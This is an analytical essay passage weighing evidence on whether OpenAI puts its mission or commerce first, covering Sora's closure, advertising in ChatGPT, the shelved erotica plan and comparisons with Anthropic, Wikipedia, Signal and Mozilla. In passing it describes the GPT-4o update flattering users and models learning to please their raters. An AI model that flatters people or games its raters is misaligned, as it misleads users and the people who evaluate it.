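Altman explained, "It's always about compute." He told the Mostly Human podcast that the next generation of models was about to do something very important and that OpenAI had to concentrate its computing power on "automated researchers and companies". The week before, Fidji Simo had told employees that OpenAI was moving from "side quests" to coding and business users (Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*). OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's chips before the announcement to a new model, code-named Spud, which powers coding and business products.

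Economists define the opportunity cost of using something as the value of its best alternative use. Suppose a group of chips costs $1.5 million a day to run and earns $0.5 million a day from video, a loss of $1 million. If the same chips could earn $2.5 million a day from a coding product, switching would leave the company $2 million a day better off. If the video app broke even, the company would still gain $1 million a day by switching. These gains depend on chips being scarce. If the company could rent as many as it liked at the same price, it could run the coding product on new ones, and closing the video app would save only the $1 million daily loss.

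The reporting largely supports Altman's explanation. Tangermann concludes from the Wall Street Journal's findings that OpenAI closed Sora because it needed chips, rather than because of Sora's bills or the legal risk from copyright infringement. The need was more urgent because Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI in coding. Sora had also lost its technical lead. When OpenAI announced the closure, its best video model ranked 19th on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

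Closing Sora had other benefits. Some people inside OpenAI worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand, and Axios noted that the company removed a whole category of copyright and safety risk before its planned share offering. These were probably secondary reasons, because OpenAI had known about the copyright risk since launch and had kept the app open.

The closure is little evidence of OpenAI's priorities. A commercial-first company would have moved the chips to products that earn more, while a mission-first company would have moved them to research or to tools it considered more useful than a video feed. A reasonable estimate is that either company would have closed the app with a probability of 0.8, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The division of the chips between business products and research would be more informative, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

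### Whether the launch-day test played a part

The closure came almost exactly six months after Altman's essay, as the software developer Manton Reece (2026) noticed. Reece thought OpenAI was right not to drag out an experiment that had proved distracting and expensive. The timing fits Altman's promise to close Sora if users' lives were no better and OpenAI could not fix the problem, but the company attributed the closure to computing power and priorities rather than to what users had said about their wellbeing. It had also published *Creating with Sora safely*, with its new feature for photos of people, only the day before it announced the closure, which would be surprising if it had just concluded that the app was bad for its users.

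Altman did mention addiction in the podcast interview. Çelebi reports that Altman closed Sora to avoid adding the addictive features that would have made it commercially viable. Business Today's *I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) reports more narrowly that his worry about addiction was a reason not to put Sora into ChatGPT. This fits better with his direct quotations about the closure, which concern computing power. In July he told another podcast that he had made himself "get addicted to TikTok" while OpenAI was developing Sora, and had deleted it after a three-hour session (The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026)). He therefore went ahead with a feed of short videos even though he understood the danger from experience.

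If OpenAI did reject addictive features that would have made Sora profitable, it gave up money to protect users. That would be evidence that it puts its mission first, though a commercial-first company could have made the same choice. Running the features would have required scarce chips, and by the time of the interview a jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harmful design.

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, was angry that companies seem to change only for business reasons, not because of real harm. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) also quotes his view that the app "normalized a world" in which people are unsure if a video is real, whether it shows a joke or a war. That effect will outlast the app. Gregory's criticism of companies' motives is persuasive about the closure but too sweeping for Sora's whole history, since OpenAI restricted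 some videos when families and actors complained.

### Why the research needed a social feed

OpenAI's strongest mission-related argument for Sora was that video models learn how the physical world works. To predict what happens next in a video, a model has to represent how objects move, fall and collide. OpenAI said that when a basketball player missed a shot, earlier models sometimes made the ball jump to the hoop because the prompt asked for a basket, whereas in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. A model that gets such physics right could help train robots by letting them practise a task in simulation before trying it with real objects.

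This is a serious research aim that many people in the field share. OpenAI chose its own examples of Sora 2's grasp of physics, but Mowshowitz, who disliked the app, thought from early reactions that the model largely lived up to them. The argument supports building the model, but not building a social network around it. Even OpenAI, in its launch announcement, presented the app as a way for people to have fun with its models while it worked toward general-purpose simulation, and did not claim that the research depended on the app.

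A feed could have helped the research by supplying data. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* points out that Google and the Chinese companies behind TikTok and Kwai train video models on huge quantities of new footage from their own platforms, along with records of how people respond to it. OpenAI had no such platform, and Sora's feed contained videos made by OpenAI's own model, so a new model trained on them could learn the old one's mistakes about physics. Likes and remixes would show which videos people enjoyed, but that is much less useful for robotics than for entertainment, because a clip of a cat on a figure skater's head can be very popular even if its physics is wrong.

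OpenAI's developers also argued that releasing the technology in stages prepares society for it. People need to learn that realistic video can be fake, and they may learn faster by making some themselves. But OpenAI could have taught them that with a video generator alone. It already offered one on its website, and on launch day it said it planned to release Sora 2 to developers. Mowshowitz welcomed the generator and objected only to the social network.

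After the closure, OpenAI assigned the Sora team to simulation research for robotics, so it evidently thought the work could continue without a feed. It more likely launched the feed for the reasons Altman gave on X, to please people and to make money, and to compete with Meta, which had already announced its own feed. Entertainment is a real benefit, and a mission-first company might have offered it if chips had been plentiful. With chips scarce and the risk of addiction known, a commercial-first company might have launched the feed with probability 0.5 and a mission-first company with probability 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The 0.2 already accounts for the safeguards and for Altman's promise to close the app if it made people's lives worse.

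## What a mission-first organisation would plausibly have chosen

People who take OpenAI's mission seriously could disagree about what to do with a chatbot. Some would want to give it to as many people as possible, some would worry mainly about its effects on users, and others would use it to pay for research. The same product choice can look commercial on one reading of the mission and reasonable on another, so it helps to compare OpenAI's decisions with more than one kind of mission-first organisation.

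### Three readings of the mission

An access-first organisation tries to get capable AI to as many people as possible, especially those who cannot pay. It accepts advertising if the money lets more people use the product, and gives up revenue when a higher price or a tighter usage limit would keep people from using it.

A welfare-first organisation cares most about whether users end up better off. It holds a product back until it has reasonable evidence that it won't harm them, and accepts slower growth as a result.

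A research-first organisation raises as much money as it can for research on safe general AI. It turns money down only when earning it would set the research back, for instance by tying up scarce chips or by making regulators and its own staff lose trust in the organisation.

None of the three imaginary organisations would knowingly harm users for a trivial gain, because that would be hard to reconcile with benefiting all of humanity. With hindsight, a writer could easily describe such organisations in a way that makes OpenAI pass or fail. Applying the same rules to every decision reduces this risk, and comparing the results with how real organisations behave provides a further check.

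### What each would have done

None of the three organisations would have had much reason to rush the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, since a week's delay would not have denied anyone access and would have cost little money. A welfare-first organisation would have waited over a vague worry, and tested for sycophancy by showing the old and new versions a set of bad plans and false claims and counting how often each agreed. The other two might have gone ahead if they had heard only that the model felt slightly off, but they would have waited if their own specialists had called it sycophantic. A research-first organisation would then have had an extra reason to wait, because it wants to study problems such as models learning to please their raters.

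After the withdrawal, access-first and research-first organisations would probably have restored GG, the previous version, because it was better at mathematics and coding. A welfare-first organisation would have restored an even earlier version, or at least made the minimal effort of warning users that GG also flattered them.

The three organisations would differ more over the target for daily users. A research-first organisation would set one because investors watch the figure. An access-first organisation would care more about how many different people it reached, and someone who goes from 12 days of use a month to 18 adds nothing to that total. A welfare-first organisation would count a 5% rise as success only if the share of users showing signs of dependence stayed flat. OpenAI could have done this, since it was already estimating that share.

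An access-first organisation would accept advertising if the revenue paid for higher usage limits for free users, and would publish the limits from before and after to prove it. A research-first organisation would also accept advertising. A welfare-first one would refuse it or insist on a more restricted kind. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by dfewer published by the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, suggests two possible restrictions. Ads would depend only on the current conversation unless the user opted in to profiling, and independent auditors would check that the ad system was separate from the one that writes answers. Under the first restriction, a shoe company could reach someone because they were asking about running shoes, but not because they had discussed a knee injury a month earlier. Such ads would probably earn less, though OpenAI has not published how much less.

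Allowing sexual content would have done little for access, because the adults who wanted it could already use ChatGPT for other things. It would also have done little for research, given the modest income and the risk to OpenAI's reputation. A welfare-first organisation might have allowed it eventually, after consulting its advisers and running a trial with volunteers who had proved their age. An organisation that put access, research or welfare first would have had no reason to announce a launch month before consulting.

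All three organisations could have supported Sora's video model and offered it through OpenAI's existing video generator, without a social feed. An access-first organisation would have preferred to use the chips a feed needed for free text chats, and a welfare-first one would have avoided the risk of compulsive use. A research-first organisation would have had the strongest reason to risk a feed, because a successful one might have earned a lot from advertising, but losing the chips would also have hurt it most.

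| Decision | Access-first | Welfare-first | Research-first | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | Only if the doubts sounded minor | No | Only if the doubts sounded minor | Yes |
| Restore GG | Yes | Only with a warning | Yes | Yes, without a warning |
| Set a target for daily users | No, would count people reached | Only with a limit on dependence | Yes | Yes (any limit is unknown) |
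| Show ads to free users | Yes, if free limits rise | No, or only restricted ads | Yes | Yes |
| Announce erotica before consulting advisers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shelve erotica | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Launch Sora with a feed | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Close Sora | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three versions of a mission-first organisation would have announced erotica as early as OpenAI did, and probably none would have launched the Sora feed. None would have gone ahead with the GPT-4o release either, if its leaders had heard the specialists' warning in plain terms. For each of the other choices, at least one version would have done what OpenAI did.

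Many of those matches depend on the research-first organisation, which seeks revenue almost as hard as a commercial-first company. The two differ more in how they use the money than in what they sell. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, but the leaked figures do not show how much went to safety.

How strong the evidence from a decision is also depends on which kind of mission-first organisation OpenAI is compared with. The earlier estimate of 0.5 for the probability that a mission-first company would set the Code Orange target could be an average of 0.4 for an access-first organisation, 0.2 for a welfare-first one and 0.9 for a research-first one. The probability for a commercial-first company was also 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5 for commercial-first over welfare-first and 1 for commercial-first over research-first. On these numbers, the target is moderate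 evidence that OpenAI does not put users' welfare first, and no evidence about whether it wants the money for research or for shareholders.

### Anthropic's refusal to carry ads

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, faced the same choice as OpenAI and decided against advertising. In February 2026, as OpenAI was about to begin its ad test, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placements.

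Anthropic's argument starts from its analysis of conversations with Claude, which found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic thought that even ads in a separate box would push a company to increase how long and how often people use its chatbot, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It added that developers do not yet understand well how models turn the goals they are given into behaviour, so advertising incentives could have unpredictable results. The GPT-4o update is an example of such unpredictability.

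Anthropic conceded that transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems and that other companies could reasonably disagree. But it expected advertising, once introduced, to expand as it became part of revenue targets. Something close to that happened at OpenAI over the next ten months, though OpenAI has kept ads out of ChatGPT's answers.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the promise, which it advertised in a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and had fewer consumers to show ads to. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott credits Claude with a solid base of business users but calls it "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

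By a rough calculation, Anthropic probably gave up little revenue by forgoing ads. Altman claimed that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude. Texas has about 31 million residents, so if he was right, Claude had fewer than 31 million American users. At $2.50 per user, ChatGPT's worldwide average after Cyber Monday, ads would have brought in less than $80 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Even ten times as much ad revenue per user would have come to less than 5% of that. Anthropic was still losing money when it made the promise, so it could have used the income, but a commercial-first company in its position could easily have made the same choice.

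Altman replied on X that the campaign was "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised never to put ads into answers the way Anthropic's commercials showed. In the post, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* quotes at length, he made the stronger argument that free access gives people agency and that OpenAI's huge free audience gave it a "differently-shaped problem". Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI felt it had to reach billions who cannot pay for subscriptions.

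Altman's remark about rich people was unfair. TechCrunch pointed out in *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* that Claude also has a free tier, and paid plans starting at $17 a month. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*, found it bizarre to call people rich for paying $20 a month, which is also the price of ChatGPT Plus. But Altman was right that the two companies had different problems. Free users cost money whether or not they see ads, and OpenAI had far more of them. Its move to unlimited free text chats in August 2026 also gave his argument some substance it had lacked in February. Anthropic's measures to widen access, such as training for educators in more than 60 countries and discounts for nonprofits, reach far fewer people than a free chatbot with a billion users.

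The pledge still holds. Rijo found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the documents Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its share offering. The pledge is not permanent, though, since Anthropic wrote only that it would be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit its approach. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that a stock market listing and large financial commitments could test it. The research firm Forrester was more sceptical from the start, and its *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicted that Anthropic's ad-free status would be temporary, because companies often attract users without ads and introduce them later.

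### Wikipedia, Signal and Mozilla

Wikipedia is close to a pure access-first organisation, and it carries no ads. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, took in $208 million in the 2025 financial year, mostly from donations, and spent about $191 million, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. The foundation also earned $8.3 million, or 4% of its revenue, by selling a data service to businesses.

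The drawback of Wikipedia's approach is that it has to keep asking readers for money, which can draw criticism. In December 2026 an appeal to British readers drew a backlash from critics who asked why it needed donations when it already had so much (International Business Times UK, *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves*, 2026). Yet the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported net assets of $296.6 million in June 2025, enough for about a year and a half of spending, which seems prudent.

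Signal, a nonprofit messaging app, resembles a welfare-first organisation whose main concern is privacy. It depends on donations and an initial loan from Brian Acton, a founder of WhatsApp. Whittaker and Lund (2023), in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, expected it to need about $50 million a year by 2025 and put its staff at around 50, compared with about 3,100 at the Japanese messaging company LINE. Signal collects no data on how people use the app, so it cannot run a programme like Code Orange, and it learns about problems partly from a support team that talks to users. It also accepts higher costs, such as the more than $2 million a year it spent, at the peak, on a system for finding friends without revealing a user's address book.

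Signal introduced its first paid feature to cover the high cost of storage. It charged $1.99 a month to back up photos and other media older than 45 days, and kept text backups free.

OpenAI could apply the same principle by keeping text chats free and ad-free and charging for images, video and long research tasks. Whether it could afford this depends on the cost of a text reply, which OpenAI has not published. If 1.1 billion free users averaged three text replies a day at a tenth of a cent each, the replies would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or 3 to 4% of OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue. Subscriptions and business sales could cover that. At one cent per reply, they would cost $12 billion a year, and the case for advertising would be much stronger.

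Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, has compromised by taking advertising money indirectly. Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine and earns the money back by showing ads to people who search. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in an American antitrust case in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google. Mozilla keeps its browser free, but it relies on a competitor whose business model it often criticises.

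These organisations suggest that an access-first or welfare-first body will avoid ads if it can, and that Mozilla's route becomes more tempting as costs rise. But they are a poor guide to what OpenAI could do on donations, because its costs in 2025 were almost 180 times Wikimedia's spending, and volunteers write Wikipedia's articles. Public funding is another possibility. Raffaele Ciriello argues in *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (University of Sydney, 2026) for at least one good publicly run AI system alongside the commercial ones, and points to Apertus, an ad-free model that Swiss universities built with public funds. But building a model costs far less than answering a billion people's questions, so Apertus does not yet show that a government could replace ChatGPT.

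### What commercial rivals released

If OpenAI were commercial-first, its products should resemble those of companies that make no special claim to restraint. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok. The best known, Ani, is an anime-style character that flirts with users and wears more revealing outfits as their relationship develops. OpenAI never released anything comparable, and it dropped its own plan, which covered only written erotica.

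On video, the difference was much smaller. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated clips, on 25 September 2025, five days before OpenAI launched Sora. OpenAI added wellbeing prompts and promised to close the app if it made people's lives worse, but it chose the same basic product as Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising.

OpenAI was also late to advertising. Microsoft has supported ads in its Copilot chatbot since September 2023, and Google began testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search, in May 2025. The search company Perplexity started in November 2024, but Forrester reports that its ad business appeared to be on hold by February 2026. A commercial-first company can evidently decide that ads are not worth it, which is another reason not to read much into Anthropic's refusal to run them.

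OpenAI therefore looks more careful than xAI with sexual content, about as careful as Meta with video, and slower than Microsoft and Google to introduce ads. It may have been slower only because Microsoft and Google already had advertising businesses that they could extend to a chatbot.

### How much money would justify a product

OpenAI defends its commercial products by saying that they pay for the mission. A product passes this test if the good that its money does is greater than the harm it causes:

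*v* × (revenue − costs) > harm to users and others

Here *v* is how much good a dollar does if OpenAI has it, compared with a dollar that users keep. The costs include what the same chips and staff could have earned elsewhere. Some harms, such as a death, do not belong in a calculation like this, but it is useful for checking whether the money is large enough to matter.

With *v* set at 1 and running costs left out for advertising and erotica, OpenAI's products come out very differently:

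| Product | Money per year | People affected | Harm per person that would cancel out the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, at the Cyber Monday rate | $3 billion | 1.2 billion users | $2.50 a year |
| Erotica, on the generous estimate | $348 million | 400,000 more users with a strong attachment (hypothetical) | $870 a year |
| Sora | A loss of about $365 million | Up to a million users | None, as there was no money to offset it |

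Advertising has a reasonable chance of passing. Most people would probably not pay even $2.50 a year to avoid a labelled ad under an answer. In a February 2026 Forrester poll of 409 chatbot users, 83% said they would keep using free tiers that had ads, and only 6% said they would switch to a paid tier. The poll was not representative, and people cannot report harms they don't notice, such as a gradual change in what ChatGPT suggests.

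The case for erotica is weaker. If an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot makes someone lose friendships, sleep or work, $870 a year is little compensation, and that person would not receive it. To justify offering erotica, OpenAI would need to believe that its dollars do several times as much good as other people's.

The defence fails for Sora as it actually performed, and even at launch OpenAI was relying on the hope of making money later.

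Ad revenue should count as helping the mission only if OpenAI could not have raised the money in a less harmful way. If OpenAI could replace its ad income with a surcharge of about 9% on its other revenue, as one reading of Hitzig's proposals implies, ads add little to the mission. Anthropic's results suggest that selling to businesses is the larger opportunity. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, whereas ChatGPT's ads at their December rate would earn $750 million in a quarter. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it. A research-first organisation could thus have raised very large sums without advertising, although not every company can win the same business customers.

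Advertising revenue is also still small next to OpenAI's needs. The company expected to burn through $115 billion over five years, according to the University of Sydney. Five years of ads at $3 billion a year would cover 13% of that. If ad revenue keeps growing as quickly as it did in 2026, it will cover much more.

### Losing users to less careful rivals

Another defence, besides funding, is that people will use something worse if OpenAI holds back. This can be true. Suppose OpenAI turns down a feature that would do 100 units of harm. If 20% of the people who wanted it go to a rival whose version is twice as harmful, 40 units of harm remain, so holding back still reduces harm. If 60% go, the total is 120 units, and OpenAI would have done better to release its own safer version. Holding back reduces harm as long as the share of people who switch, multiplied by the ratio of the rival version's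 harm to that of OpenAI's, is below 1.

The little evidence available suggests that few people switch. OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating in August 2025, and many users complained, but its weekly users still grew from 800 million that autumn to about 1.2 billion in December 2026. They might have grown faster without the change. *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* (Battelle, 2026) notes that Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in early March 2026, a month after Anthropic's campaign against ads. Restraint can evidently attract people, though Anthropic was also in the news then for its dispute with the Pentagon, and one week at the top of a chart is weak evidence of lasting use.

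An organisation can keep its principles and still lose its audience to companies with other priorities. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) described Wikipedia's falling page views and fewer visitors from Google as a lasting shift. The Signpost (2025) reported record revenue for the year to June 2025, so Wikipedia's income has not suffered so far, but donations may fall later if fewer people see the appeals.

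Keeping ads out of ChatGPT would affect competition only by leaving OpenAI less money to spend on better models, since it would not drive users to a rival. The competition argument for ads therefore depends on whether OpenAI could have found that money elsewhere.

A deeper problem is that almost every company can use this reasoning. If the existence of a less careful competitor were enough to justify a product, no product would be off limits. OpenAI can point to Meta's video feed, and Meta can point to TikTok. Anthropic makes a version of the argument too. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which is much more dangerous than selling ads.

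In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. That promise covers only careful rivals, so it does not oblige OpenAI to give way to Meta or xAI. But it does mean that keeping OpenAI's lead was never supposed to be an end in itself.

The argument deserves weight when OpenAI can show that a rival is reaching the same people, that many of them would switch, and that its own version is measurably safer. OpenAI had none of this evidence for erotica or for Sora's feed. xAI's companions had been on the market for three months when Altman announced the plan for erotica, yet OpenAI later dropped the idea without any visible loss of users.
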